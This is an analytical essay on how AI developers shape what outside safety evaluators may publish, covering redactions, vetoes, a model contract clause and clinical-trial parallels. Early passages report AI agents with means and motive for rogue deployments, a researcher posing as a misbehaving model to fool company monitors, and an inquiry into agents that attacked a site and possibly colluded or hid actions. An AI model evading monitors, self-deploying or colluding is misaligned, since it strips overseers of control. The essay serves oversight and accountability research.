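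The conclusions were not especially flattering. METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, although they could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes how a METR researcher inside Anthropic acted as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately from the pilot, so it is weak evidence about the pilot's terms, but it shows that a developer accepted the publication of a weakness in its safeguards in a report that named the company.

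### What a redaction summary statement tells readers

METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. METR would have had to qualify this statement if the companies had made an important redaction that the report did not mention.

This helps readers because METR saw the material before the companies redacted it. Readers can't check METR's judgment, but it is informed by what was removed.

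However, the statement covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions, and readers may care about other things. Suppose an assessor concludes that an expert can break a model's safeguards. One success is enough to support that conclusion, so the developer could remove the success rate and the assessor could still honestly state that no redaction affected it. A customer would still want to know whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

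A clean statement can also hide how much a developer removed. METR says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it neither noted the removals nor qualified its statement because of them. Readers got the same conclusions with less evidence. ISED, by contrast, calls for evaluators to disclose enough for readers to assess an evaluation's quality and limits. Printing the number of redactions beside the statement would at least have let readers see how much supporting detail was missing.

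### What METR conceded about the pilot

METR wrote in a footnote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR's most important concession was to let a company leave unnoticed before the company had approved the use of its information.

Readers therefore know that four companies finished the process but not whether any others started it. METR does not suggest that any did. But if a fifth company had read a damaging private report and withdrawn, the public would have seen the same list of four participants and perhaps the same clean statement.

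The exit also gave each company leverage in negotiating what METR could disclose, because METR would lose a participant if the company left. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced its decision to offer the exit. The same need led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

Letting companies withdraw without public notice is easier to defend in a first trial than in a permanent scheme. A company that has never opened its records to an assessor can't predict what the assessor will find, and the option to withdraw quietly makes a trial less risky. Once assessments become routine, though, the companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw, and the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

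In explaining how its relationships with the companies affected its work, METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Careful writers drop weak claims, but METR does not say whether it was equally strict with those that flattered the companies. If it was less strict with them, the report would favour the companies even though everything in it was accurate.

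METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Its progress report describes real monitoring systems as varying in quality but does not rank them. A ranking would be useful to customers and regulators and would reward the company with the best monitoring, but it would also give the lowest-ranked company a good reason to refuse to take part next time.

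A commenter on the Substack post wrote that the footnote might be the most important part of the report, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between assessors and AI companies and links it to the lack of uniform rules. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

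### The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research set out the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

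The two sides agreed on seven questions before the work began. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the dates the investigation would cover. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

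OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. According to METR and Redwood's summary, the terms did not give OpenAI a right to approve the conclusions. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and readers could see from the statement at the top of the report whether anything important had been removed without such a description.

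The report contains several redactions that readers can see:

| What OpenAI removed or limited | How the report tells readers |
|---|---|
| Some figures about the data | A footnote says OpenAI redacted them to protect intellectual property |
| Exact quotations from the models' reasoning, which OpenAI limited to 30 | Curly brackets mark the passages that the investigators paraphrased |
| Part of the name that one agent gave itself | A placeholder in square brackets, with a footnote |
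| Some background on how the main model was trained and used | A note in square brackets where the background would have been |

Notes like these are more useful than a single statement at the top, because readers can see which findings have gaps. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, so the limit of 30 quotations removed a lot of evidence. The paraphrases preserve the meaning as the investigators understood it, but readers can't check that interpretation against the original words.

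OpenAI's right to redact was very broad because nearly everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public. OpenAI could in principle have cut the report down to little more than its scope and terms. It probably refrained mainly because readers would have seen how much was missing. The duty to report redactions therefore protected readers more than the limits on redaction did.

### Criticism of the August terms

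The clearest weakness is that OpenAI helped decide what the investigators could ask. METR had already published an outline of what an independent investigation of this kind could cover. The agreed questions left out three topics from that outline: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. A summary of redactions can't reveal such gaps, because OpenAI had no need to redact answers that the investigators never looked for.

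METR and Redwood dealt with this by listing the excluded topics. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have every report distinguish what passed, what failed and what the assessor lacked the information to judge. They would also treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding records.

The investigators were also short of time. The original plan allowed only two days on site, and they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read these, although it was one of the models under investigation. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

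Finally, OpenAI's feedback affected more than the redactions, as the investigators also corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving it. OpenAI had a right of approval over METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, yet METR said the company's review had not changed that report's tone. The comparison suggests that a developer can still influence a report without a veto. The August edits may well have made the report fairer, but readers can't tell without seeing the earlier draft or a list of changes.

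OpenAI also wrote its own report, partly informed by the investigation. METR and Redwood did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Readers could easily assume that METR and Redwood had confirmed the company's account.

METR and Redwood have a good reply to part of this criticism. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had compiled the data and then to fix gaps noted in their second report. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search, compared with about 285 before. By the end, they believed they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. A company has a strong reason to complete its data if an assessor can publish that they were incomplete. OpenAI later told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

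### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard for such work. The first version dates from December 2025. SecureBio, which helped develop it, has published an account of how it meets the standard's main requirements.

To protect its independence, SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. It asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no funding for other assessments, but its funding never depends on the results. It discloses its funding arrangements and any other conflicts of interest. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also gives strong guidance that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

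Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction. They cannot redact a result to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio also withholds information that could help somebody cause biological harm. It decides what is dangerous by using a reference set called BioTIER, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both.

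These grounds for redaction are narrower than those in METR's two 2026 projects, where companies could remove any non-public information. But even if an assessor follows every practice SecureBio describes for writing a report, the developer may still have a contractual right to block publication. SecureBio says it has published reports on pre-release assessments independently of developers, including one of GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from before a release need its approval, and SecureBio does not say whether OpenAI approved that report.

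SecureBio is also describing its own conduct. Kalkar and colleagues note that nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions to accredit AI evaluators, so readers have to trust an assessor who claims to follow the standard. Readers could still check some of the claims themselves, such as whether a report discloses its funding and redactions.

### Publication by embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies, but the terms were still under negotiation in October. Their positions, as Reuters reported them on 13 October, were as follows:

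| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the findings? | Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish | Assessors should control their findings |
| What may the company do? | Comment on and approve reports by new firms | Redact confidential information, but not approve the full text |
| What may readers learn about redactions? | Not specified | Whether the company made major redactions |

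Anthropic's exception for new firms could matter a lot. The company says it needs the right while new reviewers learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. New assessors probably make more mistakes, but a right to comment would let Anthropic point them out. The exception also gives a new firm a reason to be agreeable, since it will want Anthropic to start treating it as established. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

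The companies have also discussed how to stop evaluators from taking secrets to competitors. One proposal is for company employees to watch the embedded teams as they work. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could make the assessment less independent or credible. An evaluator may also find it harder to investigate a suspicion if the company learns of it immediately.

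Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the bar applied to organisations as well as individuals, METR could not repeat its pilot with embedded staff at all four companies at once.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. The August investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding assessors. One of the two former employees says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Even an evaluator with full publication rights will have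 less to report if employees are afraid to talk to her.

### Would developers grant access without a veto?

If developers responded to limited review by refusing access or sharing much less, an approval right might be worth its cost.

METR's pilot shows that a veto is not always necessary for deep access. Four leading developers shared internal models, raw reasoning and company records without one.

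It is much harder to say whether the companies would have taken part without the silent exit. A company that leaves a four-company report removes only its own information, and METR can still publish the rest. If a report covered only one company, leaving would probably end the project, so a silent exit would be almost as powerful as a veto. Most assessments of unreleased models concern a single developer, so the pilot is weak evidence about the cases in which researchers most often want to publish attack results.

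Other features of the pilot made it easier for the companies to accept. METR was an established assessor, each company could anonymise its information, and the report avoided comparisons. The companies might not have agreed to the same terms with an unknown university group, or for a report that named one company and described how its safeguards had failed. Outsiders also don't know what information the companies withheld but might have shared in return for a veto.

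The August investigation fills some of this gap because it involved one named company and a serious failure. But the attack was already public, and OpenAI had a lot to gain from a credible outside account. A developer with an undisclosed failure has less reason to invite outside investigators. OpenAI also had a broad right to redact.

The October negotiations are evidence to the contrary. Reuters' sources said both companies sought strict editorial control when offering unusually deep access. By 8 October, according to one person, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand. This suggests that developers prefer to keep control but will give up some of it, perhaps because their chief executives had publicly promised independence. Nobody yet knows how much access the final contracts will provide.

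Developers can also refuse access altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. The article does not link the refusal to publication terms, but it shows that even a government institute depends on the developer's consent for access.

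Legislation could change this. Kalkar and colleagues describe the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require large developers to be assessed every six months by a licensed organisation. A developer could then no longer refuse assessment because it disliked the publication terms, although it might still share as little as possible. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes a pledge to work with an outside evaluator, but it is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work.

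I think the evidence shows that developers will sometimes grant deep access without a veto, but not that they would do so routinely, especially for a critical report about one company. METR tentatively plans a similar assessment in late 2026. If METR removed the silent exit and the same companies took part again, the case for limited review would be much stronger.

### A model clause

An agreement could put limited review into practice with a short clause:

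1. **Scope.** The assessor decides whether to publish its findings and what to say about them. It may always disclose the purpose, scope and dates of the engagement, the models it tested and the text of this clause. The developer has no right to approve the report.
2. **Deadline.** The assessor sends the developer a draft at least 15 working days before publication. If the developer requests no redactions in that time, the assessor may publish. The developer may extend the period once, by up to 15 working days, to repair a flaw that the report would help attackers exploit.
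3. **Grounds.** The developer may require the removal only of words that reveal a trade secret, a sensitive security detail, legally privileged material, a third party's confidential information or usable instructions for an attack. It must give a written reason for each removal. It may not remove a finding because the finding is unfavourable, and the assessor may replace the removed words with a summary that protects the secret.
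4. **Disputes.** If the assessor disputes a removal, an independent reviewer whom both sides chose at the start reads the passage in confidence. The reviewer makes a binding decision within ten working days. The assessor may publish the rest of the report in the meantime.
5. **Public redaction note.** The report states how many redactions the developer required, the ground for each, and whether any of them removed information important to the conclusions. The assessor alone decides what the note says. If either side ends the engagement early, the assessor may disclose this and say which side ended it.

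METR gave companies only a week to review its draft, but the companies had already decided which facts METR could use. Under the review proposed here, the developer also has to check for secrets during the review period, so it needs longer. The two periods add up to 30 working days, the normal limit on delay in the EU's code of practice.

The grounds resemble those in Dario Amodei's proposal, with two changes. The first replaces "commercially sensitive" information with trade secrets, because almost any bad result could hurt a company's sales. The second adds attack instructions, which may endanger users without being secret.

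The dispute route borrows from Kalkar and colleagues, who propose an impartial authority to settle disagreements over access to information and a separate expert panel for disputed findings. They model the panel on the British financial regulator's power to order independent reviews of firms. Until AI has similar bodies, the two sides would have to name a reviewer themselves. Finding one may be hard because many people with the right expertise have worked for a developer or hope to. The developer could pay the reviewer's fee in advance, whatever the outcome, so that a small non-profit could afford to object.

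Developers would probably object most to the public redaction note and the loss of the silent exit. They might argue that even stating the ground for a redaction reveals something. The clause limits this risk by requiring only a general ground, and with OpenAI's agreement, the August report gave more detail than that about several redactions. The loss of the silent exit is a more serious problem, because it might keep some companies from ever joining. For a company's first assessment, an assessor could reasonably offer a short trial with a silent exit, if the trial ended before she reported any findings to the company.

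The clause would not stop an assessor from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. Agreeing on several assessments in advance would help, since the developer could not then drop her after the first critical report.

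## How the clauses affect which attack results are published

The model clause would stop a developer from refusing a report, but attack results can go unpublished in other ways. These are harder for outsiders to see, and some let a developer truthfully say that it approves everything it receives.

### How results go missing

Refusal is the simplest case. The assessor submits a report, the developer says no, and nobody else reads it.

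If a developer redacts an attack's success rate, the report still counts as published, so a count of refusals would miss the loss.

An embargo can make a result far less useful without suppressing it. If an assessor breaks a model in March and her paper comes out in October, the paper is too late to help a hospital that chose the model in April.

An assessor who expects the developer to object to a result may soften it or leave it out before the developer sees the draft. METR has admitted omitting some weakly supported claims that were unflattering to companies.

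Researchers can also avoid a clause by working on something else. If strict terms lead them to study a competitor's model instead, nobody runs the attack on the model with the strict terms, so there is no report to hide. That model will have fewer published flaws and may look safer than it is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose outside teams carry out 100 assessments, and 40 of them find a serious failure in a model's safeguards. The developers approve 95% of the favourable reports and 60% of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see 57 favourable reports and 24 unfavourable ones, so reports of serious failures make up about 30% of what is published instead of 40%.

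If the teams never submit a fifth of the failures, the developers receive 32 unfavourable drafts and approve about 19, and the share of published reports that show failures falls to about 25%. If the developers also hold back half of those 19 until they have replaced the models, someone choosing a model in the meantime sees failures in 14% of the reports.

| What happens | Reports that readers see | Reports of a failure | Share |
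|---|---|---|---|
| The teams publish everything | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Developers approve 95% of favourable and 60% of unfavourable reports | 81 | 24 | 30% |
| Teams also never submit a fifth of the failures | 76 | 19 | 25% |
| Developers also delay half of the remaining failures | 67 | 10 | 14% |

The distortion arises because the developers approve favourable and unfavourable reports at different rates. If they refused 40% of 100 reports regardless of result, readers would see 60, and failures would still make up 40% of them. A developer that refuses many reports at random therefore misleads readers less than one that refuses a few embarrassing ones.

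One published universal jailbreak is enough to show that an attacker can break a particular model, even if many other reports are missing. But estimating how much skill and time an attacker needs, or how often safeguards fail across the industry, requires reports of both failed and successful attacks, in proportion to how often each occurs.

### What is known about suppression in AI

No known study measures how often publication clauses keep AI attack results from the public, and no known count sorts published attacks by access route. There is also no publicly known case of a developer refusing an assessor's entire report, or of researchers withdrawing a paper because of an access agreement. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a contract that keeps drafts and correspondence confidential would also keep a refusal confidential.

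The closest direct evidence comes from informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024. In their experience, most attack research targeted Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Llama is open-weight, so attacking it put no account at risk. OpenAI's models were capable, widely used and easy to access, and the company often enforced its usage policy laxly. Many researchers waited for somebody else to go first, then copied what that person had done without penalty. Overcautious researchers often delayed disclosure, especially of the most sensitive findings.

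One would expect this if researchers were avoiding restrictive terms, but they also like downloadable models because they can inspect the internals and because the model doesn't change halfway through an experiment. The discussions produced no numbers, so nobody can tell how much of the concentration on Llama was due to fear of losing an account.

The same paper, by Longpre and colleagues, contains evidence that restrictive terms do not stop publication. It cites more than a dozen papers that describe attacks on released models, including many jailbreaks and several ways of retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Researchers published this work even though popular developers' terms prohibited much of it. However, the strictest clauses apply to unreleased models.

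Interviews with assessors could help fill this gap, but secrecy limits them too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) asked interviewees which evaluations they wanted to conduct and what prevented them, and invited them to say if they were not permitted to answer a question. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standardising how evaluators report their process, involved interviews with ten people, including several third-party evaluators. It left two of them out of the analysis because their interviews were off the record and the researchers could not confirm attributions in time. A survey about refused reports would be harder still, because some participants would break an NDA by answering truthfully, even anonymously.

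*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledged that most organisations that attack AI systems to test them "have strong counter-incentives to share their findings", because the data contain offensive material and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about the system. The paper called for a change in incentives so that more organisations would share findings when this was safe and beneficial. It did not measure how often organisations withheld findings.

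*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that public information rarely shows whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". It also warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. The paper's contributors include staff of the assessors METR and Apollo Research, who are well placed to know whether developers use that influence, but the warning gives no specific cases.

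Developers could answer much of the question by publishing a few totals each year: how many assessment contracts they signed, how many drafts they received, how many they approved, cut or refused, and how long they took. These figures would reveal almost nothing about any model. If someone independent sorted the reports into favourable and unfavourable, the totals would show whether a developer approves favourable ones more often. They would not include findings that assessors never submitted.

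### What studies of clinical trials have measured

Medicine has much better data on publication clauses. A drug company (the sponsor) often pays for a clinical trial, while doctors at universities and hospitals (the investigators) recruit and treat the patients. Before the trial starts, an ethics committee approves its protocol, the written plan for the trial. Protocols often state who may publish the results, so researchers can read the terms years later and check which trials appeared in journals.

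In 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and co-authors compared the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials with the published articles. Two Danish ethics committees had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post, summarises the findings. In half of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 41% had other constraints, such as a sponsor's right to review the manuscript. None of the articles mentioned these constraints. Of 44 protocols from 2004, 61% gave the sponsor ownership of the data, the right to approve the manuscript, or both.

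The older sample shows that sponsors could have blocked many articles. It included only trials that led to a publication, so it can't show whether sponsors ever blocked one.

Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack on academics*, reported that the researchers used Danish protocols because they could not get British ones. After they published the study, a national drug industry body publicly attacked their integrity and formally accused them of scientific misconduct.

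Ten years later, a larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved them between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of the 456, the company could reject a manuscript or at least review it, and only 39 gave investigators unrestricted rights. The other 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't obtain.

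Kasenda and colleagues then looked for the resulting articles, up to April 2013. Investigators had published 240 of the 393 trials with a constraint (61%) and 28 of the 39 without one (72%). This comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of what such clauses do, but it is weak evidence. With only 39 unconstrained trials, chance could easily explain the gap. A rough 95% interval runs from a publication rate 4 percentage points higher for the constrained trials to one 26 points lower. The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, investigators rather than companies had formal responsibility for 25 of the 39 unconstrained trials, but for only 10 of the 393 constrained ones.

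The result is also hard to apply to AI because the 86% figure combines protocols that let a company reject a manuscript with those that let it only review one, and this distinction matters most in the dispute over AI assessments. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to separate the two groups but merged them because the wording was so ambiguous. They also did not ask investigators whether companies had used their rights, and they say they cannot estimate how far the agreements delayed or prevented publication.

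The most recent of these studies, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), describes the clauses in more detail. The researchers used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the trials. Investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13 trials and could ignore them in 14. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to get the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

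| Study | Protocols examined | Protocols with a publication constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and co-authors | 44, approved 1994–95, Denmark | 40 (91%) |
| Gøtzsche and co-authors | 44, approved 2004, Denmark | 41 (93%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 that mentioned an agreement, approved 2000–03, Switzerland, Germany and Canada | 393 (86%) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42, approved 2012–13, Denmark | 30 (71%), including 29 of the 32 that industry fully sponsored |

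These studies establish that constraints are common and that readers are rarely told about them. Of the 240 published trials with a constraint in Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 177 did not mention any agreement, and in another 18 the article suggested that the investigators had been free to publish. METR's notes on how OpenAI reviewed its reports are better disclosure than this. But an AI assessor who doesn't mention the terms of her access agreement may well have signed restrictive ones.

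In 2004, Mello and co-authors asked 122 American medical schools what terms they would sign, and 107 took part. According to Kasenda and colleagues' summary of the survey, about 85% of the schools said they would not approve a clause that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish, while the other 15% would allow it. An earlier survey found that schools often signed agreements that fell short of the medical journals' standards, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002).

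Mello's survey recorded schools' stated policies, but a school may depart from its policy when a large contract is at stake. California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who thought some investigators might accept constraints "just to maintain good relations with the company". METR has described a similar pressure in its own work. Still, a university that refuses a clause protects all its researchers, because the sponsor can't turn to a more compliant colleague at the same university. People who join a jailbreak bounty on their own have no contracts office to refuse clauses for them.

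Sponsors sometimes try to stop publication. In the 1990s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, blocked a study by Betty Dong that had found cheaper versions equivalent. Pink Sheet's *Synthroid Dong Study "Lessons Learned"* (1997) reports that a former US health secretary helped negotiate the study's publication, and that an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* concluded that researchers should not sign contracts that give sponsors a veto. In 2000 Immune Response brought a $7 million legal action against the University of California, San Francisco, whose researchers had published negative results for the company's experimental AIDS vaccine. The action ended only after the university argued in a counterclaim that its contract permitted publication. Both disputes depended on the wording of a contract clause that probably seemed routine when the parties signed it.

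### The medical journals' rule

In September 2001 the editors of *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and other leading medical journals responded with a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. They refused to review or publish articles from studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They also required authors to disclose the sponsor's role, and many of the journals would ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

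The rule let a sponsor review the manuscript for a fixed period, for example 30 to 60 days, so that it could file for patents. The sponsor could not obstruct publication of the full results, "including data perceived to be detrimental to the product".

The editors understood that researchers signed bad contracts because a sponsor that disliked one investigator's demands could find another who would accept its terms. The journals could change this because academics need journal articles for their careers. An investigator could now tell the sponsor that these journals would not publish the trial if the contract included a veto.

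The rule has had mixed results. More than ten years later, 91% of the fully industry-sponsored trials in Paludan-Müller and colleagues' sample still had constraints. Some of these were compatible with the rule, which allows a review period. But 31% of the trials had a duty to comply with the sponsor's comments, which is much harder to reconcile with authors controlling their own article. No data from before 2001 separate the clauses in the same way, so it is unclear whether the rule made such terms less common.

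AI conferences and journals could adopt a similar rule, which would help academics most. A doctoral student could show a developer the rule and ask for a clause that complied with it. The rule would have less effect on assessors such as METR, which publish reports on their own websites. A disclosure rule would be easier to introduce than a ban on vetoes. Authors would state how they got access to the model, whether the developer could refuse publication, and whether it had removed anything. Readers could then at least distinguish a paper that a developer had approved from one that it had only seen.

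### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The most important similarity between clinical trials and AI assessments is that a company with a commercial interest in the result controls access to what the researcher wants to study. But they also differ in several ways, and these differences do not all support the same conclusion.

To sell a drug, companies have to submit their trial results to regulators, including unfavourable ones. Kasenda and colleagues note that researchers have compared these submissions with journal articles and found discrepancies. No regulator holds a comparable set of attack results on AI models, so AI developers could suppress more results than drug companies do, and nobody would have the records to prove it.

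However, attack results on released models are much easier to replace than clinical trial results. Half of the trials in Kasenda and colleagues' sample planned to enrol at least 318 patients, so few people can repeat a trial whose results a company has suppressed. An outsider needs only an ordinary account to attack a released model, so if a developer suppresses one report of a jailbreak, somebody else may well find the same weakness and publish it.

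Outsiders can't replicate an attack result on an unreleased model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain that independent replication requires continued access to the same model even after the developer has updated it, and that this access makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best results. Assessors rarely get such access. Apollo Research and the UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with medicine is therefore closest for unreleased models, because a suppressed result may be lost for good.

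Publishing a working jailbreak might help someone cause harm, a risk that seldom arises in medicine with findings such as a drug's failure to work. Kasenda and colleagues accept a delay in medicine for narrow reasons, such as a pending patent or the need to publish a large trial's main results first, and they reject a general appeal to confidentiality. Developers would have a better reason than either of those to refuse publication of some AI reports, at least the part that describes the method. A count of refusals would overstate the damage unless it separated the results that developers suppressed from the attack instructions that they withheld.

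A clinical trial tests one treatment on a planned number of patients and measures an outcome the investigators chose beforehand. Someone attacking an AI model may change technique every few minutes depending on how the model responds, and the most important finding may be something they weren't looking for. This makes it harder to copy medicine's main remedy for missing results, which is to register studies before they begin.

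### Registering assessments in advance

That remedy is a public registry where investigators or sponsors must list a trial before it begins. By 2005, medical journals and drug companies had agreed that all clinical drug trials beyond the earliest phase should be registered, so that readers could compare the published results with the original design, according to Psychiatric News (2005). The journals again applied the pressure, and California Healthline reported that 11 members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had said they would not publish unregistered studies.

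A trial register lets outsiders count the trials that never reached a journal. *Industry trial registrations indicate positive publication bias* (I.M. Matters, 2010) reports that researchers used the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, to identify 546 trials of five types of drug from 2000 to 2006. They found that industry-funded trials were much more likely to publish positive results than trials with other funding. This could mean that companies withheld bad results or that they ran trials they expected to succeed. Without the register, nobody could have included the unpublished trials in the comparison.

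Registers can also be incomplete. Paludan-Müller and colleagues looked for 1,401 trials that Danish committees had approved between January 2012 and March 2013, and could not identify 794 of them in any register. Some of those were probably registered but hard to find, because the committees' website gave few details to search with. But a list does little to expose missing studies if outsiders can't match its entries to actual studies.

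*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registration protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators decide on their goals, methods and analysis, and submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They then run the evaluation, explain any departures from the plan, and submit the final report to complete the registration. The protocol allows pilots and changes along the way if the evaluators document them. In one worked example, an attack study, evaluators look for prompts that make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce many false statements.

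A registered plan can specify the test while leaving the assessor free to choose how to attack the model. For a universal jailbreak, she might register the set of dangerous questions, the number of correct answers that would count as success, the number of experts and hours, and the date by which she will report. If her team fails after 200 hours, that failure is a registered result. If the team succeeds after 12 hours, readers can check in the register that she didn't choose the definition of success afterwards. She can report unexpected findings under a separate label.

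In the worked example, registration would let readers put bounds on the failure rate, though they would not learn its true value of 40%. They would know that 100 assessments had begun and that 81 reports had appeared, 24 of them reporting a failure. The rate would be 24% if none of the 19 missing reports contained a failure, and 43% if all of them did. Assessments that found failures but were never submitted for publication would also be listed as overdue. With those reports missing too, readers would see 76 reports and place the rate between 19% and 43%.

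Registration would expose refusals and long delays most reliably. It could also expose a redaction if the assessor had registered the success rate as an outcome and the report left it out. A softened conclusion would be harder to spot, although a reader could compare it with the threshold in the plan. ClinicalTrials.gov also has an entry for agreements that restrict investigators from publishing, and an AI register could include a similar entry for publication terms.

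Developers could reasonably object that a public entry might reveal that a new model was ready for testing, weeks before the company wanted competitors to know. A registrar could address this by sealing the entry until the model's release or for six months, whichever came first, so that entries for models that are never released would also become public. An overdue report may also have an innocent explanation, such as an ill researcher or a test that didn't work, so the register should let both sides add a short reason.

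An assessor under NDA may need the developer's permission to register an assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list several disclosure options for embedded assessments, the weakest of which is to publish nothing about the review. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. A public commitment to that schedule would serve part of the purpose of a register, because anyone could notice a missing report. But a developer that expects bad results has the most reason to refuse both registration and the reporting commitment. Medical journals could insist on registration because investigators needed to publish in them. For AI assessments, the pressure would have to come from governments, large customers or the assessors themselves, who could agree not to test unreleased models without registration.

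Registration suits contracted assessments much better than attacks from ordinary accounts. A student who spends an evening trying out ideas on a public model can't practically file a plan for each one. Without the developer's authorisation, she would also be announcing in advance that she intended to break its usage policy. Bounties fall in between. The company running one could register the whole programme and later publish the number of participants, hours and accepted jailbreaks, while keeping the participants anonymous.

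No register would list assessments that researchers decided not to start. The only way to learn about them is to ask researchers who turned down access what terms the developer offered and which model they studied instead. Most would be free to answer because they never signed the agreement.

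## Publishing results without naming the model

A developer can also let researchers publish a result on condition that they don't identify the model. Anthropic's bounty rules, for example, bar participants from disclosing information about the models they test. A result that doesn't identify the model would still count as published, but it is much less useful to readers.

### Ways to leave out the name

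The simplest way to avoid naming a model is to give it an anonymous label, such as "Model A". Researchers can also pool results, either by combining several developers' results into one figure or by attributing an event to one of several companies without saying which. They may give a product's name but omit the version, although developers often change a model or its filters without changing the name. They may also withhold the name until the developer releases the model.

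Suppose researchers use the same attack to ask three models 100 dangerous questions each. The models and figures in the table are invented. Alder 2 and Alder 2.1 are successive versions from one developer, and Birch 5 comes from another.

| Named | Anonymised | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 2, released in March | Model A | 48% |
| Alder 2.1, released in June | Model B | 15% |
| Birch 5, released in June | Model C | 30% |

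If the paper names the model, another team can replicate the result by running the same questions on Alder 2.1. Otherwise, the team would have to guess which model to test, and a different figure could mean either that the first result was wrong or that the team had picked the wrong model.

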